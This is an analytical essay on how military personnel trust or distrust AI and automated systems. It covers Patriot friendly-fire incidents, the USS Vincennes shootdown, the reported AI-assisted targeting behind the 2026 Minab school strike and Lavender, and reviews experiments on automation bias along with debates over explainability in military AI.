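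Hawley, who had warned about heavy reliance on automation in air defence in a 1992 working paper, traced the shootdowns to earlier problems. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor covered it in crew training. It put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and trained them in routines. The Army's own board criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. An Army briefing also stated that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at keeping track of all aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

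The job was also hard to do well. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are bad at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. If the crew also lacks training, a system with a human supervisor is fully automatic in practice.

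Hawley had warned the Army before the war, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control, and the Army's board made similar criticisms of the training.

### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents, but getting permission would often have taken too long to stop a real ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested during the war. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

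The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and an IFF check with a controller after each take-off. The US Army added more oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. It also tested a larger control centre at battalion level, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to run an engagement.

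These changes did not solve the problem. In a 2006 test of new software and the new control centre, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley's 2007 review. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard. Ten years later, Hawley reported that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

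### USS Vincennes and the opposite error

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The captain fired about seven minutes later.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the ship's recordings with what the crew had reported at the time. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code, but crew members told the captain it was descending, and one operator reported a military code associated with Iranian fighters. The operator had probably left a marker on the screen over the airport and so picked up a code from a different aircraft there. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack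 may have distorted how the crew read the data.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do. It says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation supports only the weaker claim that Aegis had the correct height and code, and people had to decide what the aircraft was. An operator who reads the wrong code has made a mistake about the data, which is different from distrusting the machine.

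The two cases show how simple remedies can fail. Telling crews to be more sceptical of their screens might have saved the Tornado, since the Patriot crew accepted a wrong label. It would not have helped the airliner, because the crew of the Vincennes acted against correct data. Both crews needed a quick way to check the reported threat against independent evidence, such as a second IFF code or a record of whether the aircraft was climbing.

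### Which lessons apply to machine learning

The calculation about false alarms applies to any classifier. When a model is used to recognise tanks, a larger share of its alerts will be false in a valley full of tractors than in an armoured battle, even if its error rate for each object stays the same. Test results could also fail to reach crews again. If technicians know that a model confuses cranes with launchers but the sergeant does not, the sergeant is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

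Investigators could read Patriot's rules and see which criteria the Tornado had met, and engineers could narrow those criteria. A learned model, by contrast, contains no written rule for "launcher" that somebody can correct. Technicians can retrain it on pictures of cranes, but they then have to test it again, because the new version may make mistakes that the old one did not.

Learned models can also change more often. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts Patriot, a mature system with a narrow job, with the large language models that the Pentagon now wants to deploy within 30 days of release. These models do many tasks and are updated every few months. A Patriot crew could in principle learn the system's few modes and known faults, but a staff officer cannot practise every question that a language model might answer, and each update may make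 some of what the officer has learned about it wrong.

Learned models' errors can also be harder to recognise. A language model can write a persuasive paragraph in support of a wrong answer, which Patriot could not do when it put the wrong symbol on a track. But learned models can also use evidence that Patriot's rules did not use, such as an object's shape in an image. A better classifier might have recognised the Tornado, although the crew would still have needed to know when to doubt its output.

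### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and there is no final count, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Gulf News).

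The school building was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures show that walls separated it from the compound by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike, although it has not publicly accepted responsibility. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces were responsible and that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that those forces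 had aimed at the school building, which would rule out a stray missile.

Most of the detail about causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times. They said that intelligence records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The old classification went into Maven, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

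The officials also described haste and too much reliance on AI. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

Cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the target.

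The UN mission says that American forces relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This could be true alongside the old classification, but planners would then have had a second reason to choose the building and a second fact to check.

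Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said people make the final decisions about what to strike and when. A senior administration official said the United States does not target civilians, and the White House and the State Department rejected the UN report.

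The Pentagon had not released its findings on the Iran school strike by November 26, although officials said in September that the investigation had been almost complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review. The public therefore does not know what the analysts saw on their screens, whether the target's record showed how old it was, or what any AI model did with this target. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to rank targets, but this does not show that Claude ranked the school.

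The evidence so far does not support the claim that AI chose the school by mistake. Kane and Chaudhry reach a similar view, pointing to old intelligence and disconnected databases. But the evidence does not rule out that the software contributed. If the officials are right, people relied on Maven for a check it did not perform, and the shorter process left them less time to do the check themselves. Staff working by hand would not have found the 2019 note in the main database either, but they might have noticed the playground in a recent picture.

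Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. The feature could help, but it may create the same misunderstanding if users think it checks more than it does.

### How long did analysts check Lavender's suggestions?

Lavender is an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Kane and Chaudhry's summary of a +972 Magazine investigation, the system flagged some 37,000 people, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. Officers estimated the error rate at 10%. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

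Israel's military disputes parts of this account. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They think the results reflected how much confidence human commanders required before accepting a target. They give no other figure for the length of a check, so how long the checks took remains uncertain.

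The two explanations would need different remedies. If reviewers had only 20 seconds, they needed more time or fewer cases. If commanders accepted a low level of confidence, even a careful reviewer could approve a wrong target while following the rules, so the commanders would have had to raise the threshold.

Reviewers could have been given more time for each name. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day could spend five minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 19 days. The extra time would help only if they could see evidence that did not come from Lavender.

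### Four different failures

These cases involve four problems that are easy to confuse. A user may not know which mode the system is in, the age or source of its data, or whether the system handles the situation well. The user may also have no time to check. The table pairs each problem with the case that shows it best and the people best placed to fix it.

| Problem | Case | Who can do most about it |
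|---|---|---|
| Unknown mode | The F/A-18 shootdown | Designers of the operator's controls |
| Unknown age or source of data | Minab, if the officials' account is right | Owners of the database |
| Unknown limits of competence | The Tornado shootdown | Testers and technicians |
| No time to check | Lavender, if the 20-second figure is right | Commanders |

A remedy for one problem may not help with another. The Tornado crew's radar data were seconds old, so a date on the screen would not have helped them. An analyst looking at the Minab record might have known exactly which mode Maven was in and still not have known that the label was years out of date.

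The screen should show, at each control, what using it will do in the system's current mode. A small "AUTO" in the corner is easy to forget in an emergency. If the control for readying a launcher had been labelled "will fire at once", the operator could have questioned the order to use it. The tactical director at battalion headquarters needed to see the same warning before giving that order. Drones that can switch between following a pilot and attacking on their own need similar warnings.

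The display should show when somebody last confirmed what a building is used for, separately from the date of the satellite picture. A building's coordinates may stay correct for fifty years while its use changes in a week, and a map can make an old label look current by placing it on this morning's picture. The display should also show where each reading came from. On the Vincennes, the military code was probably a genuine reading from another aircraft. A line on the screen linking the code to the aircraft that sent it could have exposed the error.

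An overall accuracy figure gives users only limited help in judging a system's competence. Kane and Chaudhry report that in evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024 and may no longer hold. Even an up-to-date average would hide differences in accuracy between settings such as open ground and trees. The software could compare the conditions in each picture with those in its tests and display a warning such as "few test pictures in snow". But it cannot warn about every unfamiliar case, because testers may not have thought to record the feature that matters. For Patriot to give such a warning, its designers would have had to foresee that a friendly aircraft could descend like a missile while its IFF was broken.

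Some deadlines come from the enemy and others from a commander's plan. A crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar cannot wait for a second opinion, so most of the checking has to be done beforehand, by narrowing the criteria, making sure IFF works and practising with false alarms. The school in Minab, however, was a fixed site that had been separate from the naval compound for about a decade, and planners could have looked at a new picture of it days before the war. The order for a large first-day attack made it seem that they had only several minutes.

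## Do military users trust AI advice too much or too little?

Even with enough time and up-to-date evidence, a user may follow advice that is wrong or reject advice that is right. Investigations found that Patriot operators acted on a wrong label and that the Vincennes crew acted against correct data. These investigations cannot show how often such errors happen, because investigators rarely examine decisions that turned out well. Researchers can measure this in experiments, where they know the right answer each time.

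In experiments so far, military participants were more sceptical of AI than many writers on law and ethics expected. But most of the experiments that tested decisions used officer cadets, and none put anyone in danger.

### Friend or enemy aircraft?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

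Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After each answer, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer.

The researchers varied three things about the adviser. It was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, they described it either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing, and its advice was right or wrong at random. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, the participant got no advice and could not change the answer.

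Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because there were only two possible answers and the advice was random, the adviser disagreed with the participant's first answer in only about half of those rounds. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

### How a little knowledge affects reliance

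Horowitz and Kahn also asked participants how familiar they were with AI and whether they had used it, and gave them a two-question quiz. The table shows how often the researchers' model predicts that people would change their answers after advice from an AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
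| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI were the most likely to switch to the AI's answer, while those with none tended to keep their own. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The table counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures reliance, and reading it as over-reliance is an interpretation. Better evidence comes from participants who did badly in practice. Among them, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to follow its advice.

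The figures for the highest level are also less certain than the rest. Only 25 people got both quiz questions fully right. The 16% for the combined score appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At that score, the published coefficients give about 19%. Reliance still falls after the peak, but by less than the table shows.

Less skilled participants also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Participants were also a few percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, where they could see less for themselves.

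### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
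| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, regression estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ because they are based on different sets of rounds. The 3.9% appears to be a share of all 516 rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right. The regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and practice score, uses only the rounds with wrong advice. About half of the 516 rounds, or 258, had wrong advice, and it was followed in 20 of them, or about 8%. The same calculation for the public gives 143 out of 796, or about 18%.

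The higher figures are more useful because they estimate how often a person follows the AI when it is wrong. The ranges around them are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though the cadets made only 20 of these errors.

### Did both groups really reject good advice equally often?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice. The evidence for this is weaker than for the finding about wrong advice.

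If the advice was correct in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down good advice 89% of the time. The public's figure would be 90%. These rates are hard to believe, and the way the researchers counted rejections is a simpler explanation. They defined following advice as changing an answer to match it, so a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

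If so, the measure penalises skill. Suppose each group receives correct advice 100 times, and first answers are as accurate as in practice. The cadets are already right 77 times, so if they accept the advice in half of the other 23 cases, the count is about 89 rejections. The public is already right 52 times, so if it accepts the advice in only ten of the other 48 cases, the count is 90. The totals are almost the same, although the cadets in this example are more than twice as likely to accept a correction.

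Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The same problem affects their finding that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. A better measure would include only rounds in which the participant was wrong and the adviser was right.

Even participants who truly rejected the advice were not always wrong to do so. The advice was right only half the time, so somebody who knew this would have ignored it, but participants knew only how the researchers had described the adviser. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. This suggests that cadets would pay attention to a system's test record if they were given one.

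### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets may have followed bad advice less often because West Point trains them in AI and decision-making, though the researchers say they cannot prove this. All cadets learn the basics of working with AI. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public was but less likely to think it more accurate than people, an attitude such training might produce.

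But the training was not randomly assigned, and the cadets differed from the public in many other ways. West Point had selected them, and they had volunteered for the study. They all attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. They were also more likely to be men and to study science or engineering.

The three years between the surveys may also matter. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. By 2025, many cadets had probably seen one invent a fact, which could have made them more careful. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first point is sound, but the question is how people treat AI advice, and chatbots could have changed that.

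Skill is probably the strongest rival explanation. The public scored 52% in practice, about what they would get by guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser that had had "extensive testing". The cadets could often see the answer for themselves. A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which counts against skill as the whole explanation. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably removes only part of its effect.

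The regression also gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, because people's background in AI did not predict their errors once the model accounted for which group they belonged to. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were further along the curve from the 2023 paper, towards well-judged reliance. The cadets' average AI background score was 0.41. Reliance in the earlier regression peaks at about 0.42, which would put the average cadet close to the point of greatest reliance. But the raw data from that study put the peak nearer 0.2, and the two studies calculated the score somewhat differently, so the curve does not show whether Kahn and colleagues are right.

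The study is therefore good evidence that these cadets resisted bad advice better than the comparison group, but it reveals little about why. West Point could find out whether training works by giving it to a random half of a class first and testing everyone before the other half takes it.

### What the aircraft test left out

The test covered only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. This matters because soldiers and headquarters staff may both take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

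The participants also had no time to get used to the adviser. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much units over-rely on a reliable system they have used for months.

Each person also worked alone, while military staffs work in teams. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Army research psychologist Michael Hay describes a NASA experiment with flight crews. Crews whose electronic checklist gave wrong cues made the mistakes it prompted more often than crews with a paper checklist, and they talked less before deciding. If AI has the same effect on a targeting cell, a second person may catch fewer errors than expected.

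Hay adds that a commander who follows an AI recommendation can later say they used the most advanced tool available, while one who trusts their own judgement and gets it wrong may look reckless. Survey participants don't face that kind of blame. Hay concludes that nobody yet knows how strongly automation bias will affect Army units under the stress of combat.

### Israeli personnel preferred human analysts

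The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

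*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

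This comparison measured which source people preferred, not how often they approved a bad target. A person can prefer human analysts and still accept too many recommendations from both analysts and AI, so the result is compatible with the disputed reports about Lavender. Reviewers who are cautious in an experiment may also behave differently in a war, when they have a long list of names to check and a commander is waiting.

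The approval rate alone is a poor measure of a system's influence, because even cautious reviewers may approve far more strikes if the system proposes far more targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If reviewers approved 90% of the human process's targets and only 60% of the AI's, they would approve 90 strikes a year from the human process and 10,950 from the AI.

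### Australian cadets ignored the labels

In Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, 81 Australian officer cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. They clicked to shoot, but only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of an object-recognition system, and some of the labels were wrong.

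The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong, but what the stranger carried often did. In the sharper version of one set of clips, the published model implies that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes, but the cadets seem to have relied on what they could see for themselves.

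Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Warning users without also telling them when the labels are good may therefore make them rely on the labels too little instead of too much. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

In the American checkpoint experiments, by contrast, soldiers appeared to rely on the software's estimate when the target was far away. Participants in the aircraft test also relied on AI more in harder rounds. People may ignore AI when they think they can see the answer themselves and follow it when they can't, which would mean they rely on it most when they are least able to check it.

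### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment on how officers judge AI before they use it. Senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, human control over it, and the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved.

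Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in AI the most. Trust fell by more than one point when deaths rose from no more than two to the highest number. Greater precision raised trust by almost half a point, and full autonomy lowered it by about a third of a point compared with shared control. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. They preferred regulated systems, with no clear difference between American and international rules. Their ratings did not depend on whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it.

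One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An officer with this view might reject good advice. Another officer wanted more than 95% accuracy for strikes without human control. The second officer's requirement is more useful to a designer because testers can check whether a system meets it.

Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions and expects them to apply to tactical ones too. But the officers rated descriptions of technology used by Army forces, such as strike systems, which differs from a program that advises a general on whether to escalate a war. They also learned the outcome before they rated the technology, whereas a commander has to decide without knowing how many civilians will die.

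Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed American cadets in an earlier study. Kahn and colleagues say this line of work shows that military participants trust AI in theory but are conservative about how the military should use and supervise it. According to Lushenko, a 2025 study found that senior British officers weigh largely the same factors as the Americans.

Stated trust is only a rough guide to behaviour. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve systems they do not trust. Orders, deadlines or the lack of an alternative could lead them to do so. A headquarters whose staff report low trust in a survey should not assume that they are checking the output carefully.

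### Blaming the wrong adviser

People adjust their trust after a failure, but may adjust it for the wrong system. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 civilians played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many of five aircraft to send on attack, and the other recommended how many to keep for defence. Players made a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score only at the end.

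Players changed their approach more after a bad game than after a good one. They often failed to identify which decision had caused the loss, and blamed the wrong adviser. A commander's staff could make the same mistake with separate programs for intelligence, supply and targeting. If an attack fails because the supply program overstated how much ammunition was available, officers may stop trusting the targeting program, because a targeting error is easier to imagine. The players were civilians in a short game, so this is only weak evidence of how staffs would behave.

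### Which error matters more?

Suppose 950 of a model's 1,000 labels are correct. Users who follow 8% of its wrong labels make four mistakes. If they also reject 8% of its correct labels, they make another 76. With an accurate system, mild distrust produces many more errors than mild over-reliance.

The harm done by trusting AI advice too much or too little depends on the task. A staff officer who doubts a correct label on a parked vehicle usually takes a second look and loses a few minutes, whereas following a wrong label may kill the people inside. For a crew under missile attack, rejecting a correct warning can be just as deadly. A force should therefore ask for more doubt from an officer who approves planned strikes than from an air-defence crew, and measure each group's errors separately.

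### Ranks and roles that remain untested

Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, officers from other branches, and mid- and late-career officers. Experiments with non-commissioned officers are especially important because sergeants operate much of this software. Their experience could help them spot a wrong label, or make them slow to accept a correct one that contradicts what they have learned.

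The table sets the evidence against the five kinds of user.

| User | Closest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | War-college officers' ratings of trust | Real decisions on AI advice |
| Staff officer | Israeli personnel judging strikes | Teams working through a long queue |
| Operator | Cadets in the aircraft and gunner tests | Sergeants with months on one system |
| Soldier in the field | Checkpoint simulations | Fatigue, danger and missed alerts |
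| Technician | None of these experiments | Deciding when to switch a model off |

The Israeli sample may include people from several of these roles, but its overall result cannot be assumed to apply to each one. A reserve supply officer and a full-time targeting analyst could both be counted as "military personnel" even if one trusts AI advice too much and the other too little.

None of these experiments tested advice from a language model. *Trust But Verify*, a US Air Force paper, compares language models on qualities like factual reliability and robustness under pressure, but it scores the models, not the officers who use them. The results of the aircraft test may not apply to language models, because a one-word answer about an aircraft is easier to check than a well-written argument for a plan.

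## Do users need to understand how the system works?

A user who cannot check an answer may want to know how the system reached it. For the vehicle in the wood, they could ask how the recognition model turns a picture into a label, why it labelled this picture an air-defence vehicle, or when its labels tend to be right, and these answers help different people.

| What a person understands | Example | Who can act on it |
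|---|---|---|
| How the model computes | Which calculations turn pixels into a label | Engineers and technicians, who can change the model |
| Why it gave this output | The long shape on the roof weighed most | Operators and staff officers with time to look at the picture |
| When it tends to be right | Good over open ground, poor over trees, confused by cranes | Everyone who relies on the label |

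A private flying a drone on a low battery does not need to understand the model's mathematics, but would benefit from knowing that the model confuses cranes with launchers. Researchers have not agreed on names for these kinds of understanding. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* uses "explainability" for why a model made a prediction and "interpretability" for how it did so. Many military documents use "explainability" for both.

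### The case for explanation

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) reports that "explainability and traceability" is one of six principles for responsible use in NATO's AI strategy. An explanation gives the reason for an output, while tracing the output shows which data and whose decisions went into it. At Minab, if the officials' account is right, planners mainly needed to trace the building's label to its source and date.

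Commanders also have a legal reason to ask questions. They must judge whether a target is lawful, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Commanders can apply this rule only if the system shows them when a person's status is in doubt.

Explanations also matter after a strike. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) warns that opaque systems make operations harder to assess afterwards. If investigators cannot find out why a model produced a label, they may be unable to tell whether the data, the model or a person was at fault.

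Pfaff describes a related problem with accountability. Armed forces hold commanders responsible for what they should have known. If they keep that standard, commanders may avoid useful systems that they cannot fully understand. If they hold commanders responsible only for what they could have known, commanders can use an opaque system as an excuse for poor judgement.

### Wood's case for practice

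The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that explanations mainly serve engineers, who can use them to find and fix faults. Soldiers need to predict what a system will do, and Wood thinks they learn this by training and working with it. Wood would call these soldiers "handlers" instead of users.

Some weapons choose and attack targets unsupervised, so nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might encounter, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

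When a person does supervise the system, an explanation could help, but it could also mislead. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a model examined a picture of a dog. One heat map highlighted the parts of the picture that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and another highlighted the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps looked almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing. A fuller explanation might expose the problem, but soldiers may have no time to read it and may need an engineer's training to understand it.

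Wood also worries that armed forces may assume that anyone can operate a system that gives reasons, or that training on one such system is enough for another. Explainability would then become a "check box" that replaces the practice soldiers need.

### Is a recognition model like a dog?

Wood's main analogy is a combat assault dog, whose handler cannot read its mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about dogs in general but be worse at predicting this one. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog, Buddy, and doubts a stranger could, even with a written description.

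The analogy works well for a crew that flies the same drone every day and watches what it does, but less well for the sergeant at brigade. Buddy's owner finds out within seconds whether there was food in the grass, while the sergeant accepted the merged label and heard nothing more. Without feedback, a sergeant could process thousands of labels and become comfortable with the model without learning when it is wrong. The model also gives no cue like Buddy's faster sniffing, since a wrong label can look exactly like a right one.

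Dogs also change slowly. Wood excludes systems that keep learning while in use, but routine model updates cause a handler much the same difficulty.

Practice is also a poor way to discover rare faults. If a model makes a certain mistake once in 500 labels, a sergeant who learns the true answer for 100 labels has an 18% chance of having seen it. Technicians who test the model on 50,000 pictures would see it about 100 times. They can then tell the sergeant in one sentence what to look for, and the sergeant doesn't need to know how the model works to use that advice. Müller and colleagues call the people who pass such knowledge between developers and users "integrators", and argue that discussions of military AI often neglect them.

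Wood also compares AI with a Marine's rifle, which is useful only to someone who has mastered it. But a rifle's failures are usually obvious, because it jams or the bullet misses the target.

The third comparison is with the USS Vincennes. Wood attributes the shootdown to poor teamwork between people and machines, including overconfidence in the system, and says an explanation of how Aegis worked would not have prevented it. Wood is probably right about the explanation, but overconfidence is a doubtful cause, since the crew acted against correct data. They mainly needed to see which aircraft had sent the military code.

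Wood's argument has a gap, because practice teaches users how a system usually behaves, which is not enough to judge a particular strike. The division commander needed to know that the label was based on a single picture, an older radar signal and an assumption that both came from the same vehicle. An officer can examine this evidence about the target without understanding the model, and Wood's objections to explaining the model's reasoning mostly do not apply to it.

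Wood accepts that explanations might improve a team that already works well. *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, which develops the idea of humans as handlers, also concedes that opaque systems "can never be used with complete confidence" in a particular deployment.

### Why a good record may not last

Handlers judge a system by what it has done before. Pfaff's monograph examines a more formal version of this approach, called computational reliabilism. It bases trust on tests of the model, its robustness in varied conditions, its history of successes and failures, and experts' judgement of all three.

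Pfaff considers this suitable for a model that recognises vehicles, because people can check its labels and technicians can retrain it. Even then, counting the model's right answers does not show how it reached them. Pfaff describes a classifier that seemed very good at telling huskies from wolves but was actually detecting snow in the background, so it would have been much less accurate without snow.

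A model's track record can also mislead users when the model stays the same but the terrain changes. The invented model described earlier is right 95% of the time over open ground and 60% over trees. In a campaign where 90% of the pictures show open ground, it is right about 92% of the time. If the fighting moves into forest and 80% of the pictures show trees, its accuracy falls to 67%. A sergeant who remembers the first campaign would trust it far too much in the second.

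An AI system's plans are harder to judge than its labels. Pfaff uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which more data may not solve. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, while working out what the enemy intends to do with it is closer to a mystery. A plan may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the software's reasoning, so a list of successful plans is weaker evidence than a list of correct labels. Müller and colleagues make a similar point about AI advice on whether to go to war, since nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

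Pfaff proposes judging "fit", meaning how well the people, data and software together suit the conditions they face. Staff would repeatedly score each explanation of the enemy's behaviour by how well it accounts for the evidence, whether it contradicts what other levels know, and whether it is good enough to act on. Technicians could also measure how often incoming data fall outside the range of the training data. This measure seems the most practical, because it can give a warning before anybody knows whether the outputs were right.

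Another of Pfaff's standards, "cognitive resonance", is less convincing. It measures how well recommendations match a decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, so a program could score well by agreeing with a commander who is wrong. Pfaff discusses an article by Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair in War on the Rocks, which uses General Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign as an example of a good plan that broke accepted rules. Grant left the army's supply lines behind, and even General William Sherman did not see the possibilities Grant saw. A staff that scored plans by how well they matched its expectations might have rejected Grant's plan.

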